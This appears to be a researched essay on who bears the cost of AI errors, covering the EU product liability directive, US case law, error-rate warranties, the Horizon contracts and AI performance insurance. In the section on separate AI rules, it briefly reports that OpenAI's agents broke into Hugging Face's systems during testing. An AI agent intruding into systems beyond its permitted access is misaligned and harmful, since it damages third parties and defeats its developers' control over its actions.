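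A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other circumstances, the product's ability to keep learning and, if the product is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. An emergency brake that fails to detect a pedestrian is a similar case, and a program that misses a cancer may perhaps be one too.

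Other recitals also favour victims. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer also can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so publishing a 2% error rate would not by itself protect a developer. But a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or appears later, which protects a developer whose next version makes fewer errors. The directive does not specify whether a court may consider how avoidable the harm was, so lawyers can still argue for either of the English approaches.

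The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also make certain presumptions, which the manufacturer may rebut.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect |
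| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such damage | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

Disclosure is probably the most valuable of these aids for a victim of an AI error. One wrong diagnosis could come from a system with an error rate of 0.1% or 10%, and only the developer's test results and operating records can show which is closer. The presumption about obvious malfunctions will help less often. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle, but failing to detect a tumour that good radiologists also miss is not an obvious malfunction. Claimants who rely on the last presumption do not have to explain how the AI system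 works.

#### Updates and defences

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after it released the product. It can't use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, including updates, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, though the directive does not oblige it to supply them. A court may reduce the compensation of someone who negligently failed to install an update.

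The court also has to consider when the product left the manufacturer's control. A developer that maintains its program for years may still control it during that time, and so may have to meet rising expectations. A 2% error rate that was acceptable in 2027 may not be acceptable in 2032 if ordinary products have improved.

The defence for undiscoverable defects still exists, but it is unlikely to cover a published error rate, for the reason Burton gave. It could cover a pattern of failure that nobody could have discovered. Whether a defect was discoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not on what the developer knew.

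#### Losses outside the directive

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property used only for business or for data used for business. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability under the directive. A customer whose payment a fraud detector wrongly blocks, or a qualified applicant whom hiring software rejects, must therefore rely on other laws, whatever the software's error rate.

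According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their money.

Small losses within the directive's scope will be easier to recover. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, claimants will no longer have to bear €500 of property damage themselves. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that consumers will also be able to claim for lost data. Both changes matter for software that does a little damage to many people. A manufacturer can't contractually exclude its liability to an injured person.

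#### National laws

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive into national law, and many were late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from that summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

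In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and a statement from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed that week. In Austria, a consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. A victim can't normally enforce a directive against a private company, so if a state is late to implement it, victims there would depend on judges to interpret the old national law in light of the directive.

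The directive leaves states little freedom to differ, but some differences remain. Reed Smith reports that Finland will still exclude the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose less demanding wording for the "excessive difficulties" that trigger a presumption. The EU Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

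### The dispute over separate AI rules

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament that October in which the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act covering the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules and that Europe needs less regulation.

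*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the AI Act sufficient. But fines under the Act do not compensate victims. A recent case supports the critics. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Even if the new product liability directive had already applied, Hugging Face could not have claimed under it, because the directive gives companies no claim. A developer could also argue that a system still in testing had not yet entered service.

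Reviving the 2022 proposal would do little for victims of unavoidable errors. The proposal would have made it easier to prove that a developer's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, but victims would still have had to show fault, and a developer who took every reasonable precaution is not at fault. To compensate these victims for financial loss or discrimination, legislators would have to write a new strict liability rule or extend the product liability directive.

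### American law

Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Many courts follow the *Restatements* of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its 1998 *Restatement* separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Liability for manufacturing defects is therefore strict, while the test for design defects is close to negligence. Some states, including California, also allow claims that a design is less safe than ordinary consumers expect.

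If a program runs as designed but gives a wrong diagnosis, the legal question would probably be whether its design was defective. The victim would have to propose a better design at a reasonable cost, and would fail if the only improvement cost €600,000 and prevented €250,000 of harm. A better design could use the same model but refer uncertain cases to a doctor instead of diagnosing them, which may be cheap even when no available repair would have produced the right answer.

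American law also has a doctrine for products that nobody can make safe. Comment k to section 402A of the 1965 *Restatement* gives the example of the rabies vaccine, which sometimes caused serious harm but prevented a fatal disease. Such a product is not defective if the manufacturer prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings. Courts have applied the comment mainly to drugs, vaccines and some medical devices, but a developer of diagnostic software could argue by analogy that a useful system with a clearly published error rate should not be considered defective either.

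American law treats infected blood very differently from English law. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Supreme Court of Illinois held a hospital strictly liable for blood that carried hepatitis. The state's legislature soon reversed the result, and nearly every state now exempts blood from strict liability by statute. American patients therefore generally have to prove negligence, which the English claimants of 2001 did not have to do.

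Recent American cases on AI have not settled how courts should treat a low error rate. In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using Autopilot had looked down for his phone. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The dispute was largely about whether Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, monitored drivers better and warned them more clearly. A manufacturer can do all of these without making the system better at recognising obstacles.

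In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot sued its developer. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to proceed, but not over the ideas expressed in it. The distinction resembles the European one between software and information.

*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) comes closest to the problem of unavoidable error, though it was a defamation case. ChatGPT had generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds, including that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and the court did not consider releasing a system that sometimes errs negligent in itself. Under the same reasoning about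 negligence, Walters would have had to bear the loss even if the journalist had published the false claim and ruined his career.

### Whether a certificate should be a defence

If a public authority has approved an error rate of 0.1% and a developer meets it, the developer can fairly object to a court penalising it for errors the authority expected. Jurors see the injured person but not the people the system helped. Different juries could also apply different limits to the same program, so a developer could never be sure of having done enough. Legal protection would encourage developers to seek certification, which is the idea behind Ball's plan for voluntary private verification.

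Current law gives such certificates varying weight. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's full premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a medical device's design was unsafe. The court had refused this protection to devices with ordinary clearance in 1996, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, because the clearance process checks whether a device is equivalent to an earlier one, not whether it is safe. Hickinbottom accepted in *Wilkes* that regulatory approval could be powerful evidence of adequate safety, but not a complete defence.

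The new European directive is stricter with manufacturers. Breaking a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption that the product is defective, but compliance does not create a presumption that it is safe. Compliance is a defence only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect. A certificate such as the one Levy and Perl propose would therefore only be evidence in the developer's favour.

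The strongest objection to a complete defence is that it removes the incentive to do better than the limit. Suppose the developer in the opening example could halve its errors for €100,000. This would prevent €250,000 of harm, but the developer would save nothing if its certificate protected it from all claims. The certificate may also be out of date, or based on an average error rate when the rate for one group is much higher. A complete defence would also leave about 1,000 people a year to bear losses that the authority foresaw when it approved the system.

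A certificate could instead protect the developer from accusations of negligence and from punitive damages, while victims still received compensation. The United States does something similar for vaccines. Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, manufacturers are not liable for unavoidable side effects of properly made vaccines with proper warnings, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court read this as barring all design-defect claims against them. Injured people claim from a fund, which the government finances with a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The European Parliament and Council left room for such schemes, and some member states already compensate people harmed by medicines that were not defective.

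For the program in the example, a levy of 50 cents per decision would cover the €500,000 of expected harm. Claimants would still have to show that an error caused their loss, which is easier for a mistaken payment than for a late diagnosis. The protection should lapse if the developer withheld test results, or if the error rate in use rose above the certified limit, overall or in any group for which the authority had set one. The levy should also depend on the measured error rate, so that a developer that halved its errors would pay €250,000 a year less, as it would under strict liability.

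## How contracts and insurance divide the cost of errors

Compensation funds and product liability law mainly help people injured by software. The organisation that bought the software bears most other losses, unless its contract passes them to the supplier.

Acceptance is the buyer's formal agreement that the supplier has delivered what it promised. It usually makes payment due, ends the buyer's right to reject the software and starts the warranty period. It can also shift the burden of proof about the error rate from the supplier to the buyer. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, a buyer who has accepted a product must prove any later claim that it falls short. Courts don't always treat software as goods, but software contracts often follow the same pattern.

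### Replacing "free of material defects"

Many suppliers promise that their software will be free of material defects and that they will repair any that appear. This promise suits conventional software, whose bugs a programmer can find and correct, but not a learned system. If a program that reads invoices records £1,800 as £1,300, the buyer can call the mistake a defect, and the supplier can reply that the software works as designed and that a few mistakes are normal. A court cannot determine from the word "material" how many mistakes are too many.

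A better warranty states the tolerated error rate and how to measure it. Suppose a city council buys software to read 500,000 invoices a year, and each mistake costs an average of £40 to correct. The clause could read as follows.

1. **Task.** The software records the payee, amount and due date of every invoice the Buyer receives.
2. **Error.** An invoice counts as one error if any of the three entries is wrong. Two clerks who have not seen the software's output determine the correct entries, and a third settles disagreements. The software may refer up to 5% of invoices to a clerk, and these do not count as errors.
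3. **Test set.** An independent assessor draws 2,000 invoices at random from the Buyer's last three months and keeps them from the Supplier until the test is over.
4. **Acceptance.** The Buyer accepts the software if it makes no more than 12 errors. If it fails, the Supplier may try once more on a new sample, with no more than 10 errors.
5. **Updates.** The Buyer need not install a new version until it has passed the same test on a new sample.
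6. **Remedy.** The assessor checks 2,000 random invoices each quarter. If at least 29 contain errors, the Supplier pays £40 for each error above a rate of 1%, estimated for the whole quarter. After two such quarters in a row, the Buyer may end the contract and recover that year's fee.
7. **Residual errors.** The Buyer bears the cost of errors up to 1%, and will not treat an entry made by the software as sufficient proof that anyone acted dishonestly.

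A system with a true error rate of 1% would pass one of the two attempts slightly less than 5% of the time, so passing supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A system with a true rate of 0.5% would pass on the first attempt 79% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.4% would pass 94% of the time.

The threshold for the remedy is much higher than for acceptance because the buyer now has the burden of proof. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would reach 29 errors in only about 3% of quarters, while one at 2% would do so in 97%. With 13 to 28 errors, the software would fail an acceptance test, but the buyer could not show a breach. A system at 1.5% would trigger no payment in about 40% of quarters.

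With 40 errors in the sample, the estimated rate is 2%. The council processes 125,000 invoices a quarter, so the supplier pays for 1,250 excess errors, or £50,000. The supplier would pay nothing if the sample had 28 errors but £22,500 if it had 29, which would give both sides a reason to argue over a single invoice. Starting with a smaller payment at 21 errors would remove this jump, but a supplier that kept its promise would then often have to pay because of bad luck.

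### The limit in the Horizon contracts

The contracts for Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, contained a numerical limit, a measuring period and a charge for each error, and they illustrate how such terms can fail. ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, built the system for Post Office Counters, which ran the branch network. Sub-postmasters, most of them self-employed, ran the branches and sent in a cash account each week.

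The Post Office's Horizon system went through a live trial in about 300 branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters who struggled to balance their accounts warned that "a tragedy was not far away", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office warned of Horizon software induced tragedy in 1999*. The Post Office and ICL Pathway disagreed about faults in the accounts, which they tracked as Acceptance Incident 376. The Post Office rated the incident high in severity, but Dicks (1999), in *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376*, put ICL Pathway's case for a medium rating to an independent expert.

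Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway settled the dispute over acceptance in their *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999), signed on 24 September. They agreed that acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved", although 13 incidents, including number 376, were still open. Three days later ICL Pathway sent an invoice for £68 million, according to Cipione's *Expert Report* (2022) to the public inquiry into the Post Office scandal.

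Under the agreement, no more than 0.6% of cash accounts, or about 42, could contain discrepancies in the six weeks to 14 November. ICL Pathway would pay £228,000 towards the cost of checking, plus £229 for each discrepancy. If it missed this or certain other targets, the Post Office could postpone installing Horizon in more branches, which was due to resume on 24 January 2000.

The definition of a discrepancy was narrow. The Post Office rebuilt each cash account from the individual transactions that Horizon had sent and compared the result with the account Horizon had produced. This could reveal a transaction missing from one of the records, but not a payment that Horizon had recorded twice and included twice in the account, because the two records would agree. The measure did not include comparing either record with the cash in the branch.

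### How the companies applied it

In their *Third Supplemental Agreement* (2000), Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway acknowledged that ICL Pathway had missed at least one of the November targets, without specifying which. The Post Office agreed not to postpone the rollout.

They also shortened the second accounting test, which was to have run from 3 October to 14 January, to the period from 2 December to 12 January. Discrepancies no longer counted if planned controls on product data would have prevented them, or if they came from certain causes outside ICL Pathway's responsibility, such as user mistakes. The limit stayed at 0.6%. The companies signed the changes on 19 January, a week after the new period had ended.

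ICL Pathway reported a result of 0.06%, a tenth of the limit. Sampling error can't explain the gap. If the roughly 1,800 branches scheduled for installation by then each submitted six accounts, 0.06% would mean six or seven discrepancies in about 10,800 accounts, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.1%.

The choice of weeks is a better explanation. *Third Witness Statement of Anthony Oppenheim* (Oppenheim, 2024) notes that the Post Office suspended changes to its product data every Christmas because such changes could disrupt the network. Oppenheim, who had been ICL Pathway's contract manager, reports that the error rate fell tenfold during the suspension and rose again when it ended. The companies had therefore measured Horizon under unusually safe conditions. A confidence bound would not have revealed the problem, because it is valid only if the test period resembles later use.

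Cipione could not establish exactly how the companies closed the accounting incident. In November 1999, ICL Pathway reported that the Post Office now accepted that the remaining concerns would be handled through procedures and tools rather than new software features.

The January agreement set out the statistics for telephone calls more carefully. The help desk had to follow approved scripts in 95% of calls about cash accounts, and the Post Office would choose sample sizes that kept "false failures" to 5% and "false successes" to 10%. A statistics textbook would settle any dispute about method. Even these terms were confused, because they defined the false failure rate as the share of failed measurements that were mistaken. That share depends on how often the help desk really complied, so no sample size could guarantee the 5% limit.

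### How the tolerated rate was forgotten

The January agreement also shows that both companies expected errors to continue. ICL Pathway would pay £100 or £150 for each error it reported for manual correction, unless it sent corrected data within five working days. ICL Pathway had to review its controls if more than 20 errors in a week were found after the data had reached the Post Office. When it could not tell what the correct entry should be, it had to make an assumption and inform the Post Office, but it did not have to inform the sub-postmaster.

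Oppenheim calculates that 20 errors a week would have come to about 15,000 between 2000 and 2015. If ICL Pathway had repaired a tenth of them wrongly, about 1,500 accounts would have been incorrect. These figures are hypothetical and illustrate what the contract tolerated.

During those years the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for shortfalls that appeared in Horizon. Computer errors had caused many of the shortfalls, and Computer Weekly reports that the scandal ruined hundreds of lives. The law made the accounts hard to challenge. Until April 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Sub-postmasters had no contractual right to the audit trail that might have provided such evidence.

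A low error rate also proves much less about an individual shortfall than it seems to. Suppose Horizon wrongly showed a shortfall in 0.06% of weekly accounts, and theft caused one in another 0.06%. With 17,000 branches, each cause would produce about 530 shortfalls a year. Horizon would be right about 99.94% of accounts, yet a shortfall would be as likely to come from the software as from a thief. Repeated shortfalls at one branch would not settle the question, because a systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions do. (The figures are invented, since the 0.06% in the acceptance test measured mismatches between two records, not false shortfalls.)

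Oppenheim also says that ICL Pathway's support staff had an incentive to blame users for isolated problems, because user errors did not count against the company's targets. He understands that in 2003 the Post Office removed the suspense account, which had let a branch carry an unexplained difference forward while someone investigated it. After that, a sub-postmaster had to get the problem fixed the same evening, make up the money, falsify the accounts or close the branch.

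He has an obvious interest in how the inquiry sees his former employer, and he wrote 24 years after the events, partly to correct his own earlier evidence. But the agreement supports his main point, that nobody who knew its provisions on errors could have considered Horizon's records safe beyond reasonable doubt. He believes that the Post Office never told him it intended to prosecute sub-postmasters, and that the original contract was not written with prosecutions in mind.

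In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. Appeals against the convictions began to reach the courts in 2020, according to the Post Office. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

Horizon's errors were reducible. Dicks listed separate causes for them, such as a blank field that made the software leave out transactions, and a balancing process that could run twice at once. Programmers could fix each of these, and did fix many, so a supplier could not fairly have called them unavoidable.

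Horizon shows why buyers of learned software need to consider what happens to an agreed error rate after acceptance. The people who negotiated Horizon's limits knew that some accounts would be wrong, but their knowledge did not protect the people who were later accused on the basis of its accounts. The last sentence of the invoice clause is there for this reason. Because a contract normally binds only its parties, the buyer should also tell its staff and suppliers the error rate, and give anyone it accuses the records needed to check the software's output.

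### What public buyers now ask for

Government rules for buying AI focus more on access to information than on error rates. The contracting chapter of the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises US military buyers to negotiate for training data, records of how the developer built the model, and instruments that show how the system reaches its decisions. With these, testers can judge whether a good result came from a good decision or from luck, and may need fewer tests. Suppliers often regard this information as a trade secret, so the guidebook suggests that buyers sometimes invite bids with different levels of disclosure and weigh the price of each against the testing it would save.

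The chapter sets no error rate and doesn't require the buyer to state one. It does note that a test sample matching ordinary conditions may be the wrong one for a military system that has to work in very rare events. Similarly, a council that worries more about the few invoices worth over £1 million than about typical ones could test the large ones separately, with a stricter limit.

Two memoranda that the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 require civilian agencies in the United States to test high-impact AI before use and monitor it afterwards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agencies choose the measures and limits. An executive order of July 2025 adds that contracts for language models must require the models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty. A supplier whose contract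 ends because it broke these terms must pay to remove the model. But every language model makes some false statements, and without a stated rate it is unclear how many would breach the contract.

In the UK, the Procurement Act 2023 requires most public bodies to set at least three key performance indicators for contracts worth more than £5 million, unless indicators would not suit the contract. They must also publish an assessment of the supplier's performance against these indicators at least once a year. The Act leaves the choice of indicators to the public body, so a council could include a target error rate, and the annual assessment would then show the public whether the supplier had met it.

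None of these government rules requires a buyer to agree a measured error rate with its supplier, but voluntary guidance can help buyers word such an agreement. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit criteria, defines accuracy as the closeness of a test result to an accepted reference value. It also covers testing, bid evaluation and contract monitoring. This definition doesn't set a required level of accuracy, so a buyer who uses it must add one.

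### Disclaimers

Suppliers' standard terms usually leave customers with nearly all the cost of errors. They provide the software "as is", exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and cap liability for other losses at the fees for a year or less. For example, OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. ActuIA's report on JPMorgan's AI agent, mentioned earlier, gives another example.

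Suppliers have a reasonable argument for some limit on their liability. A company that sells a general language model for a few cents per answer can't know whether a customer will use it to draft birthday greetings or to approve loans. The customer knows the stakes and can check the important answers. Unlimited liability would force the supplier to charge customers who draft greetings for the risks of those who approve loans.

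The argument is much weaker when the supplier knows the task and has promised an error rate. Only the supplier can retrain the model or hold back a bad update, and a low cap removes most of its financial reason to do so. If the invoice software's error rate rose to 5%, the council would lose £800,000 a year more than it had agreed to bear. If the cap equalled the yearly fee of £100,000, the council could recover an eighth of that loss.

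Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such caps. ICL, which later built Horizon, lost a case of this kind to St Albans council. The council had bought ICL software to administer a local tax, and an error in the software overstated the number of taxpayers by nearly 3,000, so the council set the tax too low. ICL's standard terms limited its liability to £100,000. The High Court found this limit unreasonable in 1994, partly because ICL had insurance of £50 million, and the Court of Appeal upheld that finding in 1996 but reduced the damages. The new European product liability directive does not offer similar help to a council whose software misreads invoices.

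It seems fairest for the buyer to bear the cost of errors up to the agreed rate and the supplier to bear the excess. The buyer chose to use the software knowing that rate, and could take the expected cost of £200,000 a year into account when it agreed the price.

### Insuring a stated accuracy

A supplier that might not be able to afford the excess can insure against it. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for underperforming AI since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began to offer it through the start-up Armilla in 2025. The insurer first assesses the model, then pays if its performance falls below an agreed level, such as 95% accuracy.

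Insurance does not make ordinary residual errors any cheaper. The council expects up to 5,000 mistakes a year at the agreed rate, costing £200,000, and an insurer that covered them would charge that amount plus its own costs. Insurance is useful for the less likely case in which the error rate turns out much higher than promised. If the software handles N invoices, each error costs L and the error rate is r, a policy with a 1% threshold pays

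N × L × (r − 1%)

when r is above 1%, and nothing otherwise. The insurer needs to estimate how likely each higher rate is.

| Error rate next year | Probability | Errors above 1% | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 90% | 0 | £0 |
| 2% | 8% | 5,000 | £200,000 |
| 5% | 2% | 20,000 | £800,000 |

The expected payout is 8% of £200,000 plus 2% of £800,000, or £32,000. If the insurer adds 50% for expenses, profit and uncertainty, the premium is £48,000.

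Half of the expected payout comes from the rarest outcome, and an acceptance test provides almost no information about it. If its true probability is 4% instead of 2%, the expected payout rises to £48,000, the whole premium. A house insurer can estimate such a probability from decades of fires, but an AI insurer has only a few years of records, most of them from models that developers have since replaced. The AI insurer can reduce its uncertainty by requiring fresh quarterly samples and a new test after each update, so the council's clause would also be a good basis for a policy.

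Correlated errors are a bigger problem. Suppose an insurer sells this policy to 1,000 buyers and collects £48 million in premiums. If their systems deteriorate independently, it should expect to pay about £32 million, and in 19 years out of 20 the total will be between £24 million and £40 million. But if all 1,000 use the same model and one bad update affects them all, the insurer pays nothing in most years, £200 million in 8% of years and £800 million in 2%. The average payout is still £32 million, but to survive the worst year the insurer would need another £752 million in reserve, and buyers would pay for that capital through higher premiums. Insurers can limit the danger by capping their total payout for any one model, but buyers would then lose part of their cover when a bad update caused widespread losses.

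Some insurers have responded by seeking to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

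These exclusions and the new performance policies apply to different losses. General liability insurance mainly pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, while a performance policy pays when a model misses its target. A company with a performance policy and an AI exclusion in its liability policy could recover the cost of 5,000 misread invoices, but might have no cover if a chatbot gave a customer dangerous advice.
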